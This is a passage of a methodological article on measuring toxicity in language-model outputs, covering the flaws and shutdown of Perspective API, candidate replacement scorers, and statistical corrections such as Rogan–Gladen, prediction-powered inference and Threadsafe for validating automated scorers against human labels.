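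The changes in rank make the changes in toxicity look larger than they were. After rescoring, 17th place and 34th place were less than two percentage points apart (8.3% and 10.1%). A model from Anthropic dropped five places because its share rose from 9.3% to 9.5%. HELM used 1,000 prompts with five outputs each. Even if all 5,000 outputs were independent and counted towards this metric, sampling error alone would be about 0.4 points, so many of these models were too close to rank.

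Larger differences remained, and models from Cohere, where all four researchers worked, stayed among the ten least toxic. Readers could still have relied on HELM to separate the least toxic group from the rest, but not to rank the models in the middle.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs with the date of scoring, and rescore older outputs before comparing them with new ones. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they propose that maintainers rescore a fixed set of control texts with each addition, and rescore every model if the control scores have changed.

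### What the score meant

Perspective's published definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave. The raters who labelled the training data had a looser rule, under which either was enough. Rieder and Skop quote the raters' instructions, which also cover comments "otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Friendly swearing that would drive nobody away could therefore count as toxic because it was rude, and so could a polite comment that made people leave.

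The link between toxicity and leaving is doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. This suggests that the same comment can repel some readers and attract others, which a single score for the text cannot represent. It doesn't refute the definition, because people may stay on a platform but avoid a particular discussion.

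Researchers disagree over whether a score is a probability. Welbl and colleagues call the scores calibrated, Hartmann and colleagues deny it, and both have a point. Vidgen and colleagues report that Jigsaw adjusted the scores with isotonic regression, which fits scores to the observed share of toxic texts without changing their order. Vidgen and colleagues understood the main purpose to be keeping a cutoff of 0.8 useful for moderators whenever Jigsaw updated the model. But the adjustment holds only for texts like those in the reference set, which was half toxic.

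In the sample of election tweets, a score of 0.7 corresponded to only about a 20% chance that a majority of five annotators would call the tweet toxic. The artificial 50/50 mix could explain a gap this large. By Bayes' rule, a score that means a 70% chance of toxicity in a half-toxic set means about 20% where one text in ten is toxic. The difference between the two definitions may also have contributed, because these annotators received only the published one, which is stricter than the rule used for the training labels.

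Perspective still ranked the tweets well, as measured by AUROC. The problem is reading a score as a probability, or treating everything above a cutoff as toxic. Language-model researchers mostly used a cutoff of 0.5, far below the 0.8 that Jigsaw recommended to moderators. An election tweet that barely reached 0.5 was very probably harmless.

### The shutdown

Jigsaw announced in early January 2026 that it would close Perspective API. qixils (2026) posted a copy of its email to users in *Add Perspective API* on 8 January. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day. Jigsaw's stated reasons are that AI has advanced, that there is "less demand for a standalone tool", and that it is turning to new challenges. It stopped accepting new users after February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

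Some researchers still used Perspective in its final year. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, had language models rewrite their own toxic outputs and then trained them to prefer the rewrites. Measured by Perspective with a cutoff of 0.5, the share of toxic outputs from a small Llama model fell from 26.8% to 11.4%, compared with 14.4% for a rival method, CMD. CMD uses Perspective to build its training data, so any advantage from circularity should have gone to CMD, but it still came second. From January 2027, researchers will not be able to score new methods with Perspective to compare them with these figures.

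Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including Civil Comments and RealToxicityPrompts. They published the scores and record identifiers without the texts. Because Perspective gives no version number, they recorded the time of each query. If Jigsaw retrained the model during those months, the archive contains scores from more than one version.

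Researchers can use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on old texts, but not to score the outputs of a new model. A substitute trained on the 5.9 million scores would probably come close to continuing the old series, but it would also learn Perspective's mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues want people to use the archive only for historical comparison and have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and annotation guidelines.

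### Possible successors

None of the obvious replacements solves all of the problems. This comparison follows Hartmann and colleagues' assessment.

| Scorer | Who defines what it flags | Can researchers keep a fixed version? |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Jigsaw | No |
| Detoxify | Jigsaw, through its labelled data | Yes |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | OpenAI, in 13 fixed categories | No |
| Llama Guard, ShieldGemma | Whoever writes the policy in the prompt | Yes, if they also record the prompt |

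Detoxify is the closest substitute for Perspective API, and anyone can download it and keep a copy that won't be silently retrained. But it is related to Perspective, because it was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions. It covers seven languages and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.

Switching to OpenAI's endpoint would recreate researchers' dependence on a free tool that a company controls. Hartmann and colleagues note that researchers reach the endpoint through a single name that always points to the latest model, so OpenAI can replace the model without users changing anything.

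Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take more context into account than Perspective does, but two studies that use the same model with different prompts may measure different things. General language models have the same problem. On the support forum for Discourse, a widely used forum software, people losing Perspective are advised to switch to a general language model.

Changing the scorer can also change what an evaluation detects. In *Toxicity Scorer*, a small test by the software vendor Weights & Biases, the smallest Llama Guard model did best among the open models on OpenAI's moderation data but missed some obviously very toxic comments from a Jigsaw competition. A vendor's test of a few models is weak evidence, but the difference is what one would expect from a model built around categories of dangerous content rather than rudeness. An evaluator who switches to such a model could see measured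 toxicity fall sharply with no change in the outputs. Scoring the same outputs with the old and new scorers before 31 December would show how much of the fall comes from the switch.

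## Validating and correcting a scorer with human labels

Running an old scorer and its replacement on the same outputs shows how much they differ, but evaluators need human labels for at least some of those outputs to tell which scorer is closer to human judgment. They can use these labels to measure the scorer's errors and to correct the toxicity rate they publish. Both uses depend heavily on which outputs people label.

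### Planning the study

A company that wants to know whether its new chatbot, B, is less toxic than its old one, A, should start by writing down what it means by toxicity and what it wants to claim. Claiming that B is less toxic than A requires a scorer whose errors are similar for both chatbots, while claiming that fewer than 1% of B's answers are toxic requires a false-positive rate far below 1%, or a correction. Writing the definition first also lets the company settle questions such as whether a quoted slur counts before anyone knows how the decision affects the result.

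Next, the company checks whether the scorer shares training comments, rating guidelines or a base model with the chatbots or the benchmark, and whether it was used as a filter or reward in building them. If the developers filtered B's training data with Detoxify but not A's, Detoxify and other classifiers trained on Civil Comments may favour B. The company can still use such a scorer, but it can't rely on error rates measured on A or in a published test.

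The company then fixes the scorer's version, prompt and threshold before collecting the labels. Feng, Shen and colleagues warn in *Noisy but Valid* (2026) that using the same labels to choose a judge and later to test the model makes it too easy for an unsafe model to pass. Any tuning needs its own labelled set. Arawjo notes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) that tools for building LLM judges rarely keep the tuning and test labels separate.

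People have to label outputs from both chatbots, including ones the scorer did not flag. Suppose B writes 10,000 answers and the scorer flags 500. People label 200 of the flagged answers and find 60 toxic, then label 200 of the unflagged answers and find 2 toxic. Scaling up gives an estimated 150 toxic answers among the 500 flagged and 95 among the 9,500 unflagged. About 2.5% of B's answers are therefore toxic, and the scorer flags 61% of them. Without the scaling, the scorer would seem to flag 60 of 62, or 97%. A company that labelled only flagged answers, as in the coin-flip study of safety judges, would not find out about the 95 unflagged toxic answers.

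The estimate of 95 is imprecise because it comes from only two answers. A 95% confidence interval for the toxic share of the unflagged answers runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. Even if the 150 were exact, the scorer's true-positive rate could be from 31% to 93%. Labelling more of the unflagged answers is tedious, but it would narrow this range the most.

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, shows why people should also label cases on which two scorers agree. Two LLM judges agreed on 91.6% of 3,000 responses. One author, without seeing the verdicts, labelled all 252 disagreements and 252 of the agreements. With the two groups weighted by how common they were, the judges matched these labels 91.4% and 90.0% of the time. If every verdict is either accept or reject, both judges were wrong on about 5% of responses, compared with less than 1% if their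 errors were independent. Labelling only the disagreements would have missed all of these shared errors.

Several people should rate each answer without seeing the scorer's result or the chatbot's name. The company then reports the true-positive and false-positive rates, with confidence intervals, for each chatbot and each important subgroup, such as dialects or subjects. A low average error is not enough to validate a scorer. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared LLM judges' ratings with workers' ratings. Recalibration removed nearly all of the judges' average error, but so did ignoring the judge and predicting the same constant for every response.

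The last step is to test the scorer's known weaknesses with matched pairs, such as the same comment written with "you" and with "they". For a similarity score, some pairs should change only the wording and others only the meaning. People should rate both versions in each pair. The company has to analyse these pairs separately, because including them would distort the error rates for ordinary answers.

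### How many labels are enough

If a scorer flags none of 300 randomly chosen non-toxic outputs, its false-positive rate is probably below about 1%. A scorer with a rate of exactly 1% would get through all 300 without a false flag only 4.9% of the time:

$$0.99^{300}\approx0.049$$

If a scorer makes no errors on $n$ outputs, its error rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For a model whose true toxicity rate is 1%, a 1% bound on the false positive rate is too loose, because the scorer could still flag more non-toxic outputs than toxic ones. Lowering the bound to 0.1% requires 3,000 non-toxic outputs with no false flags.

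The calculation treats the outputs as independent, but continuations of the same prompt usually are not. An evaluator therefore learns much less from 300 continuations of 12 prompts than from one continuation of each of 300 prompts.

True-positive rates are harder to measure when toxicity is rare. If 1% of outputs are toxic, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 10 toxic ones. If the scorer flags 8 of those 10, the 95% confidence interval for its true-positive rate runs from 44% to 97%.

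To compare systems, evaluators need enough labels to detect a difference in error rates. In an earlier example, false-positive rates of 2% and 6% reversed the ranking of two models. Detecting that difference 80% of the time takes about 370 non-toxic outputs from each model. In the same example, a rate of 3.6% instead of 6% was enough to produce a tie, and distinguishing 3.6% from 2% takes about 1,700 outputs per model. Checking subgroups multiplies the number of labels needed. For two systems, 300 non-toxic outputs in each of ten subgroups add up to 6,000 outputs.

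### Correcting with known error rates

Solving the flagged-share formula for the prevalence gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\text{corrected rate}=\frac{\text{flagged share}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

Medical papers call the true-positive rate sensitivity, and they report specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. With a flagged share of 12%, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected toxicity rate is

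$$\frac{0.12-0.05}{0.80-0.05}\approx9.3\%$$

If the specificity is 0.90, the same flagged share gives an estimate of 2.9%. At 0.88 the estimate is zero, and below that it is negative. Sensitivity matters much less here. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.70 raises the first estimate only from 9.3% to 10.8%.

An evaluator therefore has to report how uncertain the error rates are. Lee and colleagues add this uncertainty to the usual sampling error. If $n$ is the number of outputs with only a scorer's verdict, $s$ the flagged share, $\hat\pi$ the corrected rate, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ the numbers of labelled toxic and non-toxic outputs, the variance is approximately

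$$\frac{\dfrac{s(1-s)}{n}+\hat\pi^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}+(1-\hat\pi)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

With 10,000 scored outputs, 100 labelled toxic outputs and 200 labelled non-toxic ones, the 9.3% estimate has a 95% interval of about 5.5% to 13.2%. Almost 90% of the variance comes from estimating the false-positive rate, so scoring another million outputs would hardly narrow the interval.

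Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot sample and then splitting the remaining labels between toxic and non-toxic outputs according to which error rate adds more uncertainty. Their rule would assign about 236 of the 300 labels to non-toxic outputs and would shorten the interval only slightly, from 7.7 to 7.4 points.

In simulations, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 graded 1,000 outputs, and another 200 had human labels. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals computed from the raw judgments almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true rate.

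A valid interval can still be wider than one from human labels alone. Suppose a scorer is equally accurate on toxic and non-toxic outputs, and people label a random sample. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the correction improves on reporting the human average only if the scorer's accuracy is above about 93% when 10% of outputs are toxic, and above 99% when 1% are. None of the seven judges they tested on comparisons from Chatbot Arena met the formula's condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

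The Rogan–Gladen formula assumes that the scorer's error rates are the same for labelled and unlabelled outputs, but it allows prevalence to differ between them. Evaluators may therefore be tempted to measure the error rates once and reuse them for every new system.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023. It corrects the scorer's average directly. Suppose people label a random 1,000 outputs and call 8% toxic. The scorer flags 11% of the same outputs, so it is 3 points too high on this sample. It flags 12% of the full set, so subtracting the 3 points gives an estimate of 9%.

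PPI assumes that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs under evaluation. It does not need the scorer's two error rates, and it works with continuous scores as well as yes-or-no verdicts.

A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight the scorer deserves. It begins with the human average and adds a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap between the scorer's averages on the full set and on the labelled sample:

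$$\text{estimate}=\text{human average}+\lambda\,(\text{scorer average overall}-\text{scorer average on the labelled sample})$$

Suppose the scorer caught 64 of the 80 toxic outputs in the sample and wrongly flagged 46 of the other 920. Its sensitivity is then 0.80 and its specificity 0.95. These values match the Rogan–Gladen example, so the two corrections can use the same data. Fiedler shows that the Rogan–Gladen formula amounts to setting $\lambda = 1/(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$. The last column below assumes that the unlabelled set is very large.

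| Method | λ | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 8.0% | 0.9 points |
| PPI++ | 0.56 | 8.6% | 0.7 points |
| PPI | 1 | 9.0% | 0.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.33 | 9.3% | 1.0 points |

All four methods start from 8% and differ in how they treat the one-point gap between 12% and 11%. If the 1,000 labelled outputs are a random sample of the full set, the gap is due to chance, and PPI++ adds only a fraction $\lambda$ of it, based on how well a flag predicts toxicity. In the sample, 58% of the flagged outputs were toxic, compared with 2% of the others, so a flag raises the chance of toxicity by 56 percentage points and $\lambda$ is 0.56. If the labelled outputs came from an older, less toxic system, the gap would reflect a real difference in toxicity, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate would be right, provided the scorer's error rates had stayed the same.

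The squared correlation between the scorer's flags and the human labels determines how much precision PPI++ can gain. Here it is 0.42, which makes PPI++ about as precise as 1,730 human labels without a scorer. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2.

### How much the efficient methods gain

Chen and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, PPI++ is as precise as any estimator that uses the same information can be. Maximum likelihood, which finds the prevalence and error rates that make the observed labels most probable, is equally precise. Ordinary PPI is less precise, and Rogan–Gladen is the least precise of the four.

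In their simulations with 2,000 outputs, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI's. When the scorer was right only 60% of the time, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++'s. For scores on a scale, such as ratings from 1 to 5, they found that learning the average human rating at each score level worked better than assuming a straight-line relationship between the score and the human rating.

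They also tested the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with labels for a random 10% of the votes. In several cases, intervals from the raw judgments never contained the true win rate. PPI++ was valid, and its 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. However, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given slightly narrower intervals, about 0.23 to 0.26 wide by the standard formula. The judges were so weak that even the best correction could make little use of their judgments.

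*Right Order, Wrong Scale* reached a similar result. Estimates that combined human and judge ratings typically varied as much as those from human ratings alone, and their intervals were wider at every budget tested. The authors caution that judges may help more in other settings.

An evaluator also has to label the same unit that the published metric scores. Probability of toxicity is calculated per prompt, so labels for single continuations cannot correct it directly. The evaluator could draw random prompts and have people rate all 25 continuations of each. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) solves a similar problem in search, where people label single documents but the metric is calculated per query.

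### Comparing systems

A scorer can agree closely with people and still produce a false difference between systems. Arawjo simulated statistical tests on raw judge scores and found that, for many measures of agreement between numeric ratings, false findings were most common when agreement was almost perfect. This is probably because random errors hide a small bias. Suppose a judge overrates one system by 0.1 points and each system has 1,000 outputs. A test will usually miss the difference if the scores have a standard deviation of 3, but the difference will nearly always be significant if the standard deviation is 0.5. Arawjo's software, evalstats, therefore applies prediction-powered inference (PPI) to nine common tests.

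The software requires at least 15 human labels. That is far too few when toxicity is rare. If 1% of outputs are toxic, a random sample of 15 will contain no toxic outputs 86% of the time.

Labeling outputs from one system and reusing the error rates for another requires fewer human labels. Fiedler tested this on the biology questions where a judge had put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen, although Gemma was 4.8 points ahead. Correcting both models' scores with one set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind. The judge distinguished right from wrong answers much better for Qwen than for Gemma, and the correction formula magnified this mismatch by dividing by a small number.

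With separate labels for each model, the Rogan–Gladen estimate moved close to a tie, but its interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, but its interval, 5.9 to 23.7, narrowly excluded the true value. PPI++ is unbiased over repeated random samples, so an unlucky labelled sample may explain the overestimate.

Fiedler recommends reporting TPR minus FPR for each system, along with the difference between systems and its confidence interval. A clear difference is a reason not to share error rates between systems, but sharing them can still mislead when no clear difference appears. In mathematics, the interval included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind even though the two models were almost equally accurate.

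### Testing a limit and restricting the error rates

Sometimes the question is only whether a toxicity rate is below a limit. Feng and colleagues convert the limit into a flagged share and subtract a margin for uncertainty. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%, a limit of 5% toxic outputs corresponds to a flagged share of

$$0.05+0.75\times0.05=8.75\%$$

Suppose the scorer grades 10,000 outputs, and people label 1,000 others and find 40 toxic. The margin is then 1.3 points, so the model passes only if the scorer flags less than about 7.45% of its outputs, which corresponds to a corrected toxicity rate of 3.3%. With the 1,000 human labels alone, the model would pass at 3.9%, so using this scorer makes the test harder to pass without making it any safer.

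A more accurate judge can reverse this. In experiments on comment toxicity, hate speech and chatbot safety, the test kept the risk of passing an unsafe model at about 5%, and with accurate judges it recognised safe models more often than human labels alone did. PPI usually did better still. Feng and colleagues prefer their method because it shows which error rate caused a failed test. They describe the 5% as a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem allows an additional error that shrinks as the labelled groups grow, and they acknowledge the approximation may be poor when failures are rare.

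In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to get more accurate estimates from a small number of human labels. They use maximum likelihood but restrict the TPR and FPR to plausible ranges calculated from the same labels. This adds a little bias but reduces random variation. On comment toxicity and chatbot safety, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with the other methods, roughly the improvement that 10% more labels would bring. Splitting the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately lowered the error by up to about 30%.

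Their analysis also explains why most of the labels should go toward estimating the false-positive rate when toxicity is rare. At 1% prevalence, a one-point error in the assumed false-positive rate biases the estimate 99 times as much as a one-point error in the true-positive rate.

### Choosing which outputs people label

Random sampling wastes many labels if only a few outputs determine the result. Comments at unusual depths matter most when testing whether toxicity rises deeper in a discussion. Yue and Vance designed Threadsafe, their proposed estimator for such trends, to find the comments that matter most and send them to human raters.

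Threadsafe starts with human labels for a small pilot sample. A simple model then predicts the label of every other comment from automatic scores and the comment's place in the discussion. In four waves, Threadsafe picks more comments to label at random, favouring those with a large influence on the trend and an uncertain label. For example, a comment with a 50% chance of being toxic is about five times as likely to be picked as an equally influential one with a 1% chance.

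The estimate combines the predictions with the errors that people found in them. Each error counts in inverse proportion to the comment's chance of being picked, so an error on a comment with a 1 in 50 chance counts 50 times. On average, this cancels the mistakes in the predictions, however bad they are.

Yue and Vance tested Threadsafe on comments that all had human labels, so they knew the right answer. With 250 labels, Threadsafe's 95% intervals contained the true trend 94.8% of the time on average. PPI++ with a uniform random sample reached 89.1% across a slightly wider set of measures, and only 55% in its worst case. With 1,000 to 8,000 labels, Threadsafe's intervals for trends were typically 0.63 times as wide as PPI++'s.

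A thousand human labels were typically enough to rule out the false rise in toxicity that Claude Haiku's labels had produced, but even 8,000 were too few to distinguish the slight fall in toxicity in the crowd's labels from no trend.

### Which corrections work for a circular scorer

Developers who optimise a system against a scorer change the scorer's error rates, so a correction with the old rates can fail badly. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are toxic, and a scorer with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% flags 12.5%. The developers then train the model against the scorer. Toxicity falls to 6%, but most of the remaining toxic outputs are subtle, and the scorer now catches only 30% of them. The new flagged share is

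$$0.30\times0.06+0.05\times0.94=6.5\%$$

With the old error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula converts 6.5% to 2%. The developers would report a fall from 10% to 2%, when the real fall was from 10% to 6%. The uncorrected 6.5% happens to be closer to the true rate.

Now suppose people label 1,000 random outputs from the final model. On average, they find 60 toxic ones, while the scorer flags 65. PPI subtracts the half-point difference from the scorer's rate and estimates that 6% of outputs are toxic. The correction works no matter how the developers used the scorer, because it measures the errors that remain after training.

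The scorer has also become nearly useless. Its squared correlation with the human labels has dropped from 0.46 to 0.06, so a PPI++ estimate would depend almost entirely on the human labels. A Rogan–Gladen estimate with fresh error rates would be correct on average but have a standard error of about 3 points, four times that of an estimate from the human labels alone.

| Correction | Main assumption | Works for a circular scorer? |
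|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen with rates from older systems | The error rates have not changed | No |
| Rogan–Gladen with fresh labels | Labelled and unlabelled outputs have the same error rates | Yes, but often with very wide intervals |
| PPI, PPI++ | The labelled outputs are a random sample of the final outputs | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues' test | Same as Rogan–Gladen | Only with fresh labels |
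| Shen and colleagues' restricted estimate | The true error rates lie within the chosen ranges | With fresh labels, apart from a small bias |
| Threadsafe | The chance of picking each output is known | Yes |

Yue and Vance proved that Threadsafe's estimates of trends are unbiased for any scorer, even an adversarial one. They also tested five deliberately bad scorers, including one that gave the correct label near the start of each discussion and the opposite label further down. Threadsafe's intervals for trends and related measures still contained the true value 95.5% of the time on average. Coverage for PPI++ fell to 80% in its worst case, because its intervals were too narrow for small uniform samples.

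Fresh labels no longer give this protection if developers use them to choose the system. Suppose they compare 20 equally toxic versions, and each version's corrected rate has a standard error of 0.65 points. The version with the lowest measured rate will on average seem 1.2 points less toxic than it is. The published figure should therefore come from a new labelled sample that was not used to make the choice.

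Correcting a scorer cannot fix a bad definition of what it measures, so new human labels help little if the raters follow the scorer's own faulty guidelines.

### Cost and exposure

At 30 seconds per rating, three ratings for each of 1,000 outputs take 25 hours. That is manageable for one system, but a leaderboard with 40 systems would need 1,000 hours. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that evaluators can use the same budget to check outputs directly or to calibrate a judge. The better choice depends on how well the judge separates good outputs from bad ones and how much each kind of review costs. When there are only a few systems, toxicity is rare, and the scorer is mediocre, direct human rating is often better.

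Evaluators can also save money by using fewer raters per output. In Yue and Vance's simulations, intervals were 1.53 times as wide with one fresh rating per comment as with labels from all the original raters, and 1.16 times as wide with the majority of three fresh ratings. But collecting one rating per comment instead of three covers three times as many comments for the same price. If width shrinks with the square root of the number of comments, the single-rating intervals would then be about a quarter narrower than the three-rating ones.

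A single rating and a majority vote don't always measure the same thing. When judged by the majority of all raters, a reply to a toxic comment was 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as other replies, compared with 1.63 times when judged by one rater per comment. Single ratings also make a scorer look less accurate than it is, because some of the disagreements are the rater's mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to collect one rating for most outputs and several for a random subset.

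The efficient designs are hard on the raters. In the example with chatbot B, people read 400 answers and found 62 toxic ones, or about one in six. In a random sample, one in 41 would be toxic, and they would have to read about 2,500 answers to find 62. Yue and Vance acknowledge that sending people to likely toxic comments concentrates their exposure. Evaluators can mix in harmless texts, limit session length and let raters skip material, but skipped texts are probably more toxic than average, so the analysis has to account for them.

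### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods rely on human labels, which are an imperfect standard. Lee and colleagues treat the labels as the truth and assume that a fixed procedure resolves any disagreement. Feng and colleagues warn that a statistically valid certificate isn't a moral judgment, and that it inherits any bias in the labels.

How much this matters depends on the kind of error. Independent mistakes partly cancel when several people rate each output, though not completely when toxicity is rare. If raters wrongly call 2% of harmless outputs toxic and catch 90% of toxic ones, they will label an average of 2.9% of outputs toxic when the true rate is 1%. A perfect PPI correction would then return 2.9%, with a narrow interval around it. Having several people review every output that someone calls toxic would remove many of these false alarms with little extra work, because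 there are few such outputs.

Biases that raters share are harder to correct, because collecting more ratings doesn't remove them. If most raters find a harmless dialect rude, the corrected toxicity rate will reflect their prejudice. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own method of calibrating LLM judges, and adds that the method may fail to protect groups missing from the labelled data. Recruiting raters who know the dialect and reporting their labels separately would at least reveal the disagreement.

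For some tasks, the scorer may be more reliable than an individual rater. Tencent's translation judge, for example, was more reliable than most of its annotators. Correcting such a judge with a single annotator's labels could make the results worse, so the labels have to come from a more reliable process, such as having experts discuss difficult cases.

Toxicity labels can't be checked against a correct answer, so some of the disagreement among raters is about what the word should mean. An evaluator can label each output with the fraction of raters who call it toxic instead of choosing a single verdict. PPI can use these fractions without modification, and the corrected result is the average share of people who would call an output toxic. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't use fractions because it requires every output to be labeled either toxic or not toxic.
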